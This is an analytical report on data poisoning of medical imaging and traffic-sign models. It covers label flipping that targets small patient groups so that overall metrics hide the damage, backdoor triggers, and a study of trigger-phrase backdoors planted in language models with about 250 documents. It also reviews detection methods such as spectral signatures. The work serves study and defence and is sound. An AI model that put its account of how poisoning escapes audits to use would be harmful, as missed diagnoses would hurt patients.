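Label flipping needs no trigger, so an attacker can mark some malignant lesions as benign without altering the scans. Tired readers and faulty software introduce the same kind of error by accident, so audits of ordinary datasets also help show how easily a deliberate flip could go unnoticed.

### Where the labels come from

The most direct evidence for a lesion's label is a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. Doctors mainly biopsy lesions that look suspicious, so most images in a large collection have labels based on weaker evidence.

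A label in a clinical dataset is often one reader's opinion. For MURA, a Stanford collection of 40,561 arm and shoulder X-rays, radiologists marked each study normal or abnormal while writing their usual reports. Labels from a panel are more reliable. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) describes a test set of 500 chest X-ray studies in which the final label is the radiologists' majority vote.

Expert panels are too expensive for hundreds of thousands of images, so the labels in the largest chest X-ray collections come from text mining. Software searches each radiologist's report for disease names and for phrases that rule a disease out. The diagnoses in Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 skin photographs, come from the captions in two online atlases.

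### How often audits find them wrong

*Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) describes how one radiologist checked 50 images for each label in ChestX-ray14, the collection that Nwadike's team used. The radiologist applied a lenient rule, which accepted any label the image could plausibly support, and a stricter one, which followed normal clinical practice. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) asked two radiologists to accept or reject labels on 20 images per label from each of two collections, MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, and CheXpert, from Stanford. The labels in all three collections were produced by text mining.

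| Label | ChestX-ray14: accepted under lenient / strict rule | MIMIC-CXR: accepted by reader 1 / reader 2 | CheXpert: accepted by reader 1 / reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 76% / 62% | 85% / 80% | 85% / 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 70% / 52% | 80% / 95% | 50% / 65% |
| Fluid around the lung | 74% / 70% | 55% / 70% | 70% / 65% |
| Pneumonia | 60% / 50% | 45% / 40% | 35% / 15% |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 90% / 90% | 30% / 40% | 20% / 40% |

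With 20 images in a cell, one image changes the result by five percentage points. The second audit's overall agreement of 49% to 59% doesn't give either dataset's error rate, because the sample contained as many images of rare diseases as normal images. Pneumonia labels still performed poorly in all three collections.

The labelling software causes some of these errors. In one of Rafferty and Rajan's examples, the report described no signs of pneumonia, but the software recorded pneumonia. In 125 of the 141 images where at least one radiologist rejected a label, the written report supported the radiologist. Oakden-Rayner found a similar problem in ChestX-ray14, where 86% of the images labelled "emphysema" showed air under the skin, a different condition with a similar name. Even under the lenient rule, only 14% of the "emphysema" labels were acceptable.

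Both audits began with images that already had a given label, so they could measure false positives but not how many cases the labels missed. Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, looked for the missed cases. Radiologists reviewed 2,160 MIMIC-CXR studies and found an enlarged heart in 1,080. The dataset's labels recorded it in 14 of those, or 1.3%. The reports explicitly ruled out an enlarged heart in only 55 of the other 1,066 cases. The rest didn't mention it, probably because it was already known or irrelevant to the reason for the X-ray.

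This result is more consistent with the table than it appears. Of the 16 studies labeled positive for an enlarged heart, 14 were labeled correctly, and Rafferty and Rajan's readers also found that positive labels in MIMIC-CXR were usually right. The errors are mainly in the negative labels. The 1.3% figure probably doesn't hold for the whole dataset, because about 92% of the audited studies were labeled "No Finding", so the sample had a high share of reports that would omit an enlarged heart. The labels also agreed better with the radiologists for other conditions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.01 for an enlarged heart, 0.12 for partial lung collapse and 0.32 for fluid around the lung.

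Skin datasets have similar problems. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) cites a check in which two dermatologists found that 69.0% of 504 Fitzpatrick17k images were clearly diagnostic of their label. The rest include ambiguous photographs as well as wrong diagnoses. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) checked all of Fitzpatrick17k, but only for labels that were clearly wrong. They combined the votes of medically screened crowd workers, weighting each worker by estimated skill, and classed 5,346 labels (32%) as errors. Three dermatologists then reviewed 400 of the images, and their majority verdict matched the crowd's on 67% of them. The true error rate could therefore differ considerably from 32%, but it is unlikely to be small.

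### What a flipped label does to a probability

Let η(x) be the true probability that the lesion in image x is malignant. Suppose a share ρ of the malignant lesions, chosen at random, receive the label "benign", while every benign lesion keeps its correct label. An image then has the label "malignant" only if the lesion is malignant and its label escaped the flip:

P(label "malignant" | x) = (1 − ρ) × η(x)

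A network trained in the usual way learns how often each label goes with each kind of image. With enough data its output approaches this product instead of η(x). If the software reports cancer when the output is above 0.5, it now reports cancer only when

η(x) > 1 / (2(1 − ρ))

| Share of malignant lesions labelled benign (ρ) | True probability needed to pass a 0.5 cut-off |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
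| 0.1 | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 |
| 0.3 | 0.714 |
| 0.4 | 0.833 |
| 0.5 | above 1, so never |

The loss of sensitivity (the share of true cases that the model finds) depends on how many patients fall between the old requirement and the new one. If almost every cancer in the data is obvious, with a true probability of 0.95, flipping 20% or 40% of the labels barely lowers sensitivity, but flipping 50% makes the model miss every case.

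A developer could also easily reverse that collapse by lowering the cut-off. An obvious cancer would still get an output of 0.475, just below the current cut-off, so lowering it to 0.4 would restore detection. For a general cut-off c, detection requires η(x) > c / (1 − ρ), so it disappears completely only when ρ reaches 1 − c. A screening tool with a cut-off of 0.2 would keep some sensitivity until 80% of the labels were wrong.

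The formula also explains why AUROC, a common test metric, doesn't detect the damage. Random flips shrink every output by the same factor, so the images stay in the same order, and AUROC depends only on that order.

The formula describes an ideal learner. Real networks can memorise individual labels, including wrong ones, and their outputs are often more extreme than the true frequencies, so the formula should predict the direction of the effect better than its exact size.

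### Two percent of the patients

An attacker who flips half of all cancer labels would be easy to catch, but one who flips labels only in an age group with 2% of all cancers would probably be harder to detect.

A hypothetical test set contains 1,000 cancers, and a model trained on clean labels finds 900 of them. The age group has 20 of the cancers, of which the clean model finds 18. The attacker flips half of that group's cancer labels in the training data, or 1% of all the cancer labels. If the network trained on these labels can recognise the group, ρ is 0.5 for those patients and the network finds none of their 20 cancers. Overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 88.2%. It can't fall by more than two points because the group contains only 2% of the cancers. With 1,000 cancers, the 95% margin of error around 90% is about ±1.9 points, so a reviewer could reasonably attribute the drop to chance.

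Testing the group separately would expose the attack with very little data. If the model still found 90% of cancers in that group, the chance of it missing five out of five would be one in 100,000. Even a test set with the same flipped labels would reveal the problem, since the model would miss the 10 cases that kept their correct label. But the developer has to think of testing that group and know which patients belong to it.

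The network has to be able to recognise the group too. Let g(x) be the probability that a patient with image x and cancer belongs to the group. Then

learned probability = η(x) × (1 − ρ × g(x))

If the images contain no clue to age, g(x) is 0.02 for every patient, and flipping half the group's labels raises the requirement only from 0.5 to 0.505 because the other patients' correct labels outweigh the flipped ones. If an image makes membership in the group 90% likely, the requirement rises to 0.91.

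*The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) developed this argument and measured how well networks can identify groups. The AUROC for telling men from women was at least 0.98 on chest X-rays, 0.72 on skin images and 0.64 on photographs of the retina. An attack on women's labels should therefore be much more selective in a chest dataset than in a retinal one. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), a general machine-learning study, also states that damage stays within the targeted group if the group is distinct enough for the model to learn it separately.

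### Experiments with deliberate flips

Jones and colleagues tested the prediction by relabelling a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. For each of 11 combinations of dataset and patient characteristic, they trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals. Where the AUROC for identifying the group was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly for either group. Where groups were easier to identify, accuracy fell more for the targeted group and the other group was mostly unharmed.

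The team reported accuracy, which understates missed disease. If 10% of a group is ill and sensitivity drops by 20 points, accuracy drops by only two points. The models may therefore have missed some cases even in the skin and retinal experiments that showed no significant fall in accuracy.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) took 26,684 chest X-rays labelled for signs of pneumonia and changed between 5% and 100% of the positive labels in one age or sex group to "no finding". They then calculated the model's false negative rate, the share of pneumonia cases it missed (1 minus the sensitivity).

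Patients aged 20 or under, who accounted for about 6% of the training images, were the most affected age group with all three network designs. When the team flipped 75% of their positive labels, their false negative rate rose significantly, but neither their AUROC nor the model's overall performance changed significantly. This is what the formula predicts. The group's AUROC dropped below the overall figure, by 0.05, only when the team flipped every positive label. At that point the formula gives every patient in the group a probability of zero, so it no longer ranks them.

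The collapse at 50% did not happen. With half the labels flipped, the young patients' false negative rate was still 4 percentage points below the overall rate, and with three quarters flipped it was 5 points above. The cut-off probably explains this. Instead of 0.5, Kulkarni and colleagues used the value that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared), which tends to be well below 0.5 when disease is uncommon.

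An experiment targeting girls and young women aged 20 or under, who made up about 2% of the training images, also didn't match the arithmetic. As the team flipped more of this group's labels, the group's false negative rate didn't rise relative to the overall rate, but the rate for boys and young men of the same age did. The network may have learned to recognise young patients without separating the sexes well at that age. The test set had only 137 images from the targeted group, and not all of them showed pneumonia, so chance could also explain the result. The 2% calculation is best read as a worst case that requires a group the network can easily identify.

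Kulkarni and colleagues call the attack undetectable, which is true for a developer who looks only at overall scores. Comparing false negative rates by age before and after the poisoning would reveal the change, but a developer normally has only the poisoned model. Young patients started with a lower false negative rate than average, so flipping somewhere between half and three quarters of their labels would raise it to match everyone else's, and a comparison between groups would then show no difference.

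Label flips can also target a type of disease. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes a test on retinal scans that show drusen, deposits under the retina. The model had already learned to separate two other diseases from healthy eyes. Further training added drusen scans, with a random portion of them relabelled "healthy", and accuracy fell significantly. These flips don't target a patient group, so the model only has to recognise the disease, which its developers are already training it to do.

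### Chest drains, rulers and pen marks

In all these experiments, the network has to learn to associate a wrong label with a feature of the image. Accidental shortcuts are evidence that medical data contain many such features.

Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain. Oakden-Rayner found drains in 80% of the ChestX-ray14 images labelled "pneumothorax", often with no other visible sign of a collapse. Labels were right in 90% of the whole sample but in only 60% of images without a drain, though the second figure would rest on about ten images. A network can score well on this dataset by detecting drains, but it would then do worst on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. The audit found a correlation between drains and the label in the data but didn't test whether any network relied on it.

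Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify which of four collections a chest X-ray came from, using only its pixels. It was nearly perfect, with an F1 score of 0.993 (a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms). The network may have used clues such as text markers, scanner hardware and the way each hospital processes its images. If one hospital's labels were wrong, a network could therefore learn the error for that hospital's images only, just as it can for one sex or age group.

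Rulers and surgical pen marks could play the same role in skin images, since doctors tend to measure or mark the lesions that worry them. Suppose pen marks appear beside 30% of the melanomas in a training set and 3% of the harmless moles. A mark would then multiply the odds of melanoma by ten, whatever the lesion looked like. A network that learned this association would raise false alarms on marked moles and might miss unmarked melanomas. Cropping the image to the lesion removes many of these marks, but it can't remove a drain that lies across the lung.

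### Telling malice from ordinary error

A high error rate by itself is weak evidence of deliberate poisoning. In the enlarged-heart audit, 98.7% of the true cases had a negative label with no attacker involved, a larger ρ than in almost any poisoning experiment. Errors clustered in one disease are also weak evidence by themselves, because text mining fails systematically on particular words and reporting habits.

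Software that ranks labels by how likely they are to be wrong is little help with skin images. Gröger and colleagues tested several such programs on Fitzpatrick17k. The best had an AUROC of 0.58, and Confident Learning, a widely used method, scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. At most 35 of each program's 100 most suspect labels were errors, compared with about 32 in a random draw. These errors occurred naturally, and deliberately flipped labels on obvious melanomas might stand out more. The study's dermatologists agreed only moderately about which labels were wrong, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0.667 is the usual minimum for reliable data.

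Auditors can also check labels against the process that produced them. Text-mining software gives the same output each time it processes the same report, so an auditor who has the reports and the original version of the software can run it again. Any label that differs from the new output must have another explanation, such as tampering or an undocumented correction. This check requires a record of how each label was produced, and it would miss an attacker who had altered the reports or the software.

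For labels made by hand, an auditor can compare annotators. Suppose honest readers call 10% of melanomas benign, and one reader does so for 10 out of 50. About one honest reader in 40 would do that badly by luck. At 20 out of 50, the odds are roughly one in 40 million, so luck is no longer a credible explanation, though poor training or an unusually hard batch of images still is. An auditor can use statistics to identify whose labels need checking, but would need other evidence, such as access logs or a motive, to show malice. A developer can correct the labels without knowing whether the errors were deliberate.

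### What a second reading or a biopsy recovers

A second reader catches many flipped labels but also raises false alarms. Suppose 10,000 images are labelled "benign" and 50 of them are melanomas whose labels were flipped. A reader who recognises 80% of melanomas and correctly clears 90% of harmless lesions would find 40 of the 50 but would also question 995 correct labels. Only about 4% of the questioned labels would be wrong, so somebody would have to review them again.

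Panels reduce the false alarms, but the result depends on what counts as a vote. In *Multi-task Learning for Chest X-ray Abnormality Classification on Noisy Labels* (2019), two experienced radiologists re-read 565 chest X-rays, and the existing label counted as the third vote. This is reasonable when errors are accidental, but if an attacker has flipped the label, both radiologists must vote against it to correct it. If each would recognise 80% of the cases independently, they would correct 64% of the flipped labels. They would correct up to 80% if they tend to recognise the same cases.

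Partial correction can still help considerably. If an attacker flipped half the positive labels and the panel restored 64% of those, ρ would fall from 0.5 to 0.18. The model would then detect any lesion with a true probability above 0.61, whereas before it detected none. Adding more readers can't settle every case, though. Rafferty and Rajan's two radiologists disagreed on about a fifth of the images, often because one of them couldn't see the disease.

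A biopsy settles many of those cases because it doesn't depend on the image, and it is also the best check for labels flipped from malignant to benign. If a pathologist confirmed the cancer, the laboratory has its own record of the diagnosis, and an auditor can search the "benign" images for patients with a malignant result. This costs far less than having the images read again, but it works only while someone can still link images to patients, and public datasets usually remove those links to protect privacy. The search also can't confirm the labels of the many harmless-looking lesions that nobody biopsied. No audit seems to have measured how many wrong labels this search would find. For an enlarged heart or pneumonia, there is usually no tissue to examine, so an auditor would need a different test, such as an ultrasound of the heart or a CT scan from about the same date.

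## Deployed systems: the incident record and estimates of harm

In the experiments on road signs, driving software and medical scans, the researchers did the poisoning themselves. Confirming an attack on a real product would require finding a backdoor or deliberately altered labels in a car or imaging device in service, and showing that someone else had put them there. None of the experiments includes such a case, and neither does *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, in which Farhad Abtahi and three colleagues in Sweden and Spain reviewed 41 studies and built eight scenarios of attacks on health care. They call the scenarios "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents".

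The review covered research papers in English from 2019 to 2025. Recall notices, crash investigations, incident databases and regulators' files on faulty devices are separate records, so finding no case in the papers doesn't show that those records contain none.

Abtahi and colleagues also draw on two real events, neither of which was data poisoning. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders compromised a software vendor's build process and reached thousands of its customers. The other event involved a race-adjusted formula for estimating kidney function, which delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation for decades, until 2022. Anyone could inspect that formula, so the case shows that medicine can be slow to correct a systematic error even when nobody is hiding it.

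### Why an attack might go unreported

Suppose a car with a backdoored sign recogniser drives through a stop sign and hits another car, and the attacker removes the sticker that triggered the backdoor before investigators arrive. The investigators can establish that the car didn't stop, and perhaps that its software misread the sign, but software can misread signs without an attacker. To confirm poisoning, they would need the exact version of the model, its training data and a reason to suspect either. In a hospital, the harm may be a few more missed tumours than usual over many months, with no single event to investigate.

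A simple calculation gives an idea of how much the silence tells us. If investigators would confirm any one attack with probability d, the chance that n independent attacks produce no confirmed report is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If each attack had a 5% chance of leading to a confirmed report, ten attacks would produce no reports 60% of the time, and fifty attacks 8% of the time. If the chance were 50%, ten attacks would almost certainly produce at least one report. Nobody knows the actual chance. If it is low, the absence of reports is only weak evidence of safety. That absence isn't evidence that attacks have happened, since there would also be no reports if nobody had tried.

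Abtahi and colleagues give several reasons why d may be low in health care. Hospitals trust their vendors and rarely audit purchased models, while vendors have legal and reputational reasons to deny a compromise. Most hospitals also avoid searching large sets of identifiable records for anomalies because they fear breaking privacy law. Abtahi and colleagues want regulators to set up reporting schemes for suspected manipulation of medical AI.

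In *Veneno digital* ("digital poison"), a newspaper article for the Spanish public, the same team (Vega Barbas, Abtahi and colleagues, 2026) states that the law restricts the cross-checking between hospitals needed to detect poisoning. They are more careful in their journal paper, where they note that US and European privacy rules allow processing for health care operations or legitimate security interests, and call the difficulties "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers".

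### Altered signs in front of production cars

Researchers have tested the sign recognition in production cars with evasion attacks, which use road signs designed to fool it. These tests don't measure poisoning. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) got different results in a broader test, described in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tested four 2023 or 2024 car models from popular US brands, using stop signs and 25 mph signs with patterns from three published attacks meant to hide a sign from the software. Because the cars' software is secret, they had computed each pattern on one of two research networks. They tested each of the 30 resulting combinations of car, sign, attack and network in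 three drives at 5 mph.

Only two of the 30 combinations worked, and both hid the stop sign from the same car model in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tried the attacks on unfamiliar networks. The cars read every unaltered sign correctly. Three runs are too few to establish a rate for any one combination, since a pattern that works 60% of the time will still fail all three runs in about one case in sixteen. But chance can't explain why the other 28 combinations all failed in every run.

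Wang and colleagues think that part of the explanation may be memory. They displayed a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while a false sign needs to succeed only once. If each of m moments is independent and the attack succeeds with probability p at each, then

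chance of hiding a real sign = pᵐ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If an attack has a 90% chance of working at each of ten moments, hiding a sign succeeds 35% of the time and showing a false sign succeeds almost always. If the chance is 50%, hiding succeeds in about one in a thousand approaches. Successive camera frames are not independent, so the real gap between the two kinds of attack is probably smaller. Even so, when the team rescored earlier attacks to account for memory, some with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

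However, memory doesn't explain the car results well. The one model without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign detection, and the one model that the attacks fooled had memory. Differences between the manufacturers' networks probably mattered more.

This kind of memory would protect against backdoors that hide signs, because a car may register a stop sign before it is close enough for a trigger like the marks in *FIGhost* to work. But it would make it easier for a backdoor to create a false stop sign, since one misread frame would be enough.

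The team judged success by the sign displayed on the dashboard, so the test doesn't show whether any car would have braked. Their estimate that the results cover at least 33.2% of US sign-recognition systems sold in 2023 is also generous, because it counts all sales of five brands although they tested cars from only four.

### What Abtahi and colleagues measured and what they projected

The abstract of the Abtahi analysis gives figures of 100 to 500 poisoned samples, success rates of at least 60%, and detection delays of 6 to 12 months. The first two figures come from other researchers' laboratory experiments. The delays are the team's own judgement, because there is no documented attack from which to measure them.

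| Scenario | Poisoned material assumed | Estimated time to detection | Authors' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector misses cases in one demographic group | 250–300 images in a million | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Language model favours certain medications | 100–200 of 1,000–5,000 examples | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Scheduling software favours certain providers | No number given | 3–6 months | Medium |
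| One hospital corrupts a shared pathology model | Updates from one of 20–50 hospitals | Over 1 year | Medium |
| Fake patients give scripted histories | 200–500 people | Over 1 year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation favours certain centres or groups | 500–1,000 of over 100,000 records | 3–5 years | Low |
| Crisis triage disadvantages certain groups | 300–500 records | Over 1 year | Low |
| Vendor's base model carries a backdoor | 1,000–2,000 samples | Over 1 year | Medium |

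The headline delay of 6 to 12 months matches only two of the eight scenarios, and five have delays of more than a year. The paper gives 6 to 24 months elsewhere and "often 12-24+ months" in its conclusion. These estimates are too loose for a hospital to plan its monitoring around any one of them.

The confidence ratings are more informative. Abtahi and colleagues reserve "high" for scenarios that health care studies directly support, and they give that rating to none of the eight. "Medium" means the support comes from similar studies in related fields.

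Some of the measured figures are hard to trace. For convolutional networks, the type usually used to read X-rays, the analysis lists attacks with 100 to 500 poisoned samples, success rates of 70% to 95%, and datasets of 10,000 to a million images. It cites the 2019 journal version of *BadNets* for these figures and for the claim that an attack needs about 200 to 400 poisoned samples whether the network was trained on 10,000 images or a million. The road-sign dataset that Gu and colleagues used in the 2017 version had fewer than 9,000 images, so it is unclear where the comparison with a million comes from.

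For vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, the analysis cites a 2018 paper, published about two years before researchers introduced that design. Its appendix lists ten more references, which may supply some of the missing support.

When choosing the 41 studies, Abtahi and colleagues gave priority to papers that reported reproducible attacks with numerical results. That is a reasonable way to show that attacks are possible, but a collection of successful attacks can't show how often attacks fail.

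The experiments also don't match the attacker in the scenarios. The team's typical attacker is an insider who can add training data but can't change the deployed model's inputs, for example by pasting a patch onto a patient's scan. The laboratory success rates therefore apply to this insider only if the trigger already occurs in patients' images, as signs of age or sex do.

One calculation in the analysis makes poisoning look harder to find than it would be. If one of 50 hospitals contributes 20,000 images and 250 are poisoned, the poisoned images make up 0.025% of the shared collection, which the team describes as invisible to statistical checks. But they are 1.25% of that hospital's own images, so a random check of 300 of those would include at least one poisoned image about 98% of the time, although the checker would still have to recognise it.

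### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

Abtahi and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends on the absolute number of poisoned samples, not their share of the dataset. If they are right, collecting more clean images does not protect a hospital. Vega Barbas and colleagues say in the newspaper article that evidence categorically refutes the idea of safety in numbers.

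The claim comes mainly from a study of language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens (fragments of words) and planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

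According to a newspaper headline, 100 false samples are enough to sabotage medical diagnoses, but poisoning with 100 documents failed in the main study behind that claim. Other researchers have succeeded with 100 examples when fine-tuning a language model, so the minimum depends on the model and the task.

Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could hide a diluting effect of their extra training data. To check this, Souly and colleagues trained their two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They also fine-tuned one model of fixed size with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. The number of poisoned examples remained the main influence on whether the backdoors worked, but models needed more of them when they were concentrated in a few batches, and further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors. The study didn't test whether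 backdoors planted in early training would survive the later safety training that commercial models receive.

Abtahi and colleagues explain the pattern by repetition: three to five passes through the training data turn 250 poisoned samples into 750 to 1,250 exposures. But the clean samples are repeated just as often, so repetition alone can't explain why they fail to dilute the poison.

A better explanation starts from the spare pixel that illustrated Manoj and Blum's argument, which is 0 in every clean image and 1 in every poisoned one. A training step changes the weight on that pixel only if the batch includes a poisoned image. With k poisoned images, E passes through the data, B images in each batch and a step size of η, the weight can grow by at most about

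η × E × k / B

The size of the dataset doesn't appear, because extra clean images only add steps that leave this weight alone. If the developer fixes the number of steps S instead of the number of passes, a dataset of N images gets S × B / N passes, and the limit becomes

η × S × k / N

Now the share, k/N, matters. It also matters if training uses weight decay, a common practice that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, because additional clean steps then weaken the backdoor. And if the trigger is an object that also appears in clean images, such as a traffic cone, training on those images pushes the weight back. This reasoning holds for a simple classifier that adds up weighted pixels, and real networks follow it only roughly.

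The evidence from image models is mixed on whether a backdoor's strength depends on the number of poisoned images or their share of the training set. At the same poisoning rate, Wu and colleagues' fluorescent marks worked far better on the large German set of traffic signs than on the small Belgian one, which suggests that the number matters. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, planted backdoors in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The backdoors were about equally strong in training sets of different sizes, except when only 75 of more than a million images were poisoned. Dilution may start to matter when the number of poisoned images is close to the minimum needed for a backdoor to work.

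In a separate test, Carlini and Terzis tried to make CLIP misclassify one chosen picture. They succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned images among 3 million, and 20% of the time with 15 among 15 million, which is the same share. If success depended only on the number of poisoned images, the second rate should have been higher. But the two datasets differ in other ways, and each rate comes from only 32 models, so chance could account for part of the gap.

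In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) kept the share of poisoned images at 1% and varied the size of the dataset. They found no consistent trend in the attacks' success. If only the number of poisoned images mattered, the attacks should have worked better on larger datasets, where 1% is more images. Abtahi and colleagues cite this study to support their claim, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that the share is a poor way to compare attacks. In some tests, training methods had a larger effect than either the share or the number. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images, a routine step for most developers, cut one attack's success rate from 88% to 19%.

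Many studies can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned images from the effect of their share of the dataset, because they raise both together. *CIS-BA* (2025) tested a backdoor in an object detector, triggered by a person holding an umbrella overhead. The success rate rose with the poisoning rate and levelled off above 0.9%. Because the size of the dataset was fixed, 0.9% is also a fixed number of images.

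The effect of flipped labels depends on the share of a group's positive labels that are flipped, because the group's correctly labelled images contradict the false ones. Neither the language-model result nor the spare-pixel argument therefore applies. Suppose the attacker in the pneumonia scenario labels sick patients in one demographic group as healthy. If 50,000 of the million images show pneumonia and the group accounts for 10,000 of those, 250 flips change 2.5% of the group's positive labels. By the formula for flipped labels, the true probability of pneumonia needed to pass a 0.5 cut-off would rise only from 0.5 to 0.513. The attacker would need 5,000 flips to stop detection in the group. If the group had only 500 cases, 250 flips would be enough.

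The share also matters for an attack that aims to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text in which they had corrupted a share ε. They then measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text, and found that the relative loss of quality Δ roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where C and a are numbers fitted to the results. If the loss varies smoothly around its lowest point, theory gives a value of 2 for a, so twice the poison would do four times the damage. The experiments gave values that weren't whole numbers and that changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Halder and colleagues did not measure the success of backdoors, so their results don't conflict with those of Souly and colleagues.

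Developers of driving or imaging models should not count on a large dataset to dilute a distinctive trigger. But the figure of 100 to 500 samples has not been established for medical images, and it should not be applied to label flipping.

### From a wrong output to an injury

In a car, a misread stop sign causes a crash only if several other things go wrong. The map and the car's memory of the sign must fail to correct the error, the driver (if there is one) must fail to brake, and another road user must be in the way. A laboratory success rate covers only the first step. In a hospital, the software's error has to get past the radiologist, and the missed or delayed diagnosis has to change the patient's outcome. Both paths fit one formula:

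expected harm = n × s × f × h

Here n is the number of cases with the trigger, and s is the attack's success rate in real use. The factor f is the share of wrong outputs that nothing else corrects, and h is the share of uncorrected errors that cause serious harm. Every input in the following table is an assumption chosen to illustrate the calculation.

| Assumed input | Stop sign, per day of attack | Cancer scans, per year |
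|---|---|---|
| Cases with the trigger (n) | 200 cars that use the poisoned model | 100 patients with cancer |
| Attack success in use (s) | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Wrong outputs that nothing else corrects (f) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Uncorrected errors that cause serious harm (h) | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Expected serious harm | 0.07 people | 4.5 patients |

For cars, s is the chance that the attack hides a sign at all ten moments, given a 90% chance of success at each. Using the laboratory figure of 0.9 instead would make the estimate more than twice as high.

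The factors aren't independent, so each one has to be measured among the cases that reach its step. For example, a faint tumour may be easier for the attack to hide and easier for the radiologist to miss. A value of f measured on ordinary tumours would then be too low.

For scans, f should include only the misses that the wrong advice causes. The table assumes that radiologists miss 10% of these cancers when the software is right and 40% when it is wrong, a difference of 0.3. They might miss more because they trust the software's negative result or look less carefully at regions it hasn't marked, a tendency known as automation bias. A reader study can measure this effect by having radiologists interpret the same images with correct advice, deliberately wrong advice and no advice, but the 0.3 does not come from such a study.

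A reader study may also overstate how often radiologists would catch the software's errors in a clinic. If a quarter of the advice in the experiment is wrong, radiologists may soon learn to distrust it, whereas in a clinic where the software is nearly always right, they may have stopped checking. The result also wouldn't apply to software that only sorts the reading list, where f is the share of patients whose delay nobody notices in time.

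The result is extremely sensitive to the inputs. If the true value of each input could be anywhere from a third of the assumed value to three times it, with s capped at 1, the estimate for scans would range from about 0.06 to about 240 patients a year. More realistic limits would give a narrower but still wide range. Published success rates help estimate only one of the four factors, and they come from laboratory conditions.

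The two attacks also cause harm at different rates. The attacker at the junction has to leave the trigger in place, and at 0.07 people a day would seriously injure one person in about two weeks on average. The attacker targeting scans doesn't have to return if the trigger is a feature of the patients themselves, so the harm adds up until someone detects it. At 4.5 patients a year, about two would be seriously harmed if detection took 6 months, and nine if it took 24 months. Abtahi and colleagues assume that a poisoned base model from a vendor could reach 50 to 200 institutions. If each had 100 such patients, 225 to 900 patients would be seriously harmed each year.

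The same assumptions give a rough check on the estimated detection delay. Radiologists would normally miss 10 of the 100 cancers a year, and with the attack they would miss 25. A hospital that counted misses in the affected group would expect 5 in six months but find about 12. Chance alone would produce 12 or more only about once in 180 such periods, so half a year of data could raise suspicion. But a hospital learns of a missed cancer only when the patient returns with symptoms or has another scan, which may take a year or more. For cancer, a delay of 6 to 12 months therefore looks too short, even if the hospital counts misses in the affected group separately.

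## Finding and removing a backdoor: what the tests show

Counting missed cancers exposes a poisoned model only after it has harmed patients. The ways to find a backdoor earlier depend on what the person checking can access. A developer usually has the training data and can search it for poisoned images. A hospital or carmaker that buys a finished model may have only its weights. Someone who sends images to a vendor's software has neither the data nor the weights, and can check only the images.

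### Searching the training data

Before a network chooses a class, it converts the image into a list of numbers called activations. A backdoored network classifies both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with the trigger as speed-limit signs, but for different reasons, so their activations tend to differ. Two methods from 2018 search each class for this difference.

The spectral signatures method scores every image by how far it lies from its class average in one direction. Software takes the activations aᵢ of all images with the same label, subtracts their average ā, and finds the direction v in which the results vary most. An image's score is its squared projection on that direction:

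sᵢ = ((aᵢ − ā) · v)²

If the poisoned images form a separate group, the gap between them and the genuine images accounts for much of the variation in the class, so the direction v runs from one group to the other. The average lies closer to the larger group, so the poisoned images score higher as long as they are the minority.

Activation clustering condenses each image's activations to about ten numbers, then uses the k-means algorithm to divide the images in each class into two groups. If one group is much smaller than the other, it may be the poisoned one. But k-means returns two groups even for a clean class, so the method needs a limit on how large a suspicious group can be.

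In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Suresh Tamang of the University of the Cumberlands tested both methods and a combination of them in September 2026. A suspicious group could make up at most 35% of its class. Each image's combined score was half its spectral rank within its class, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus 0.5 if clustering flagged it.

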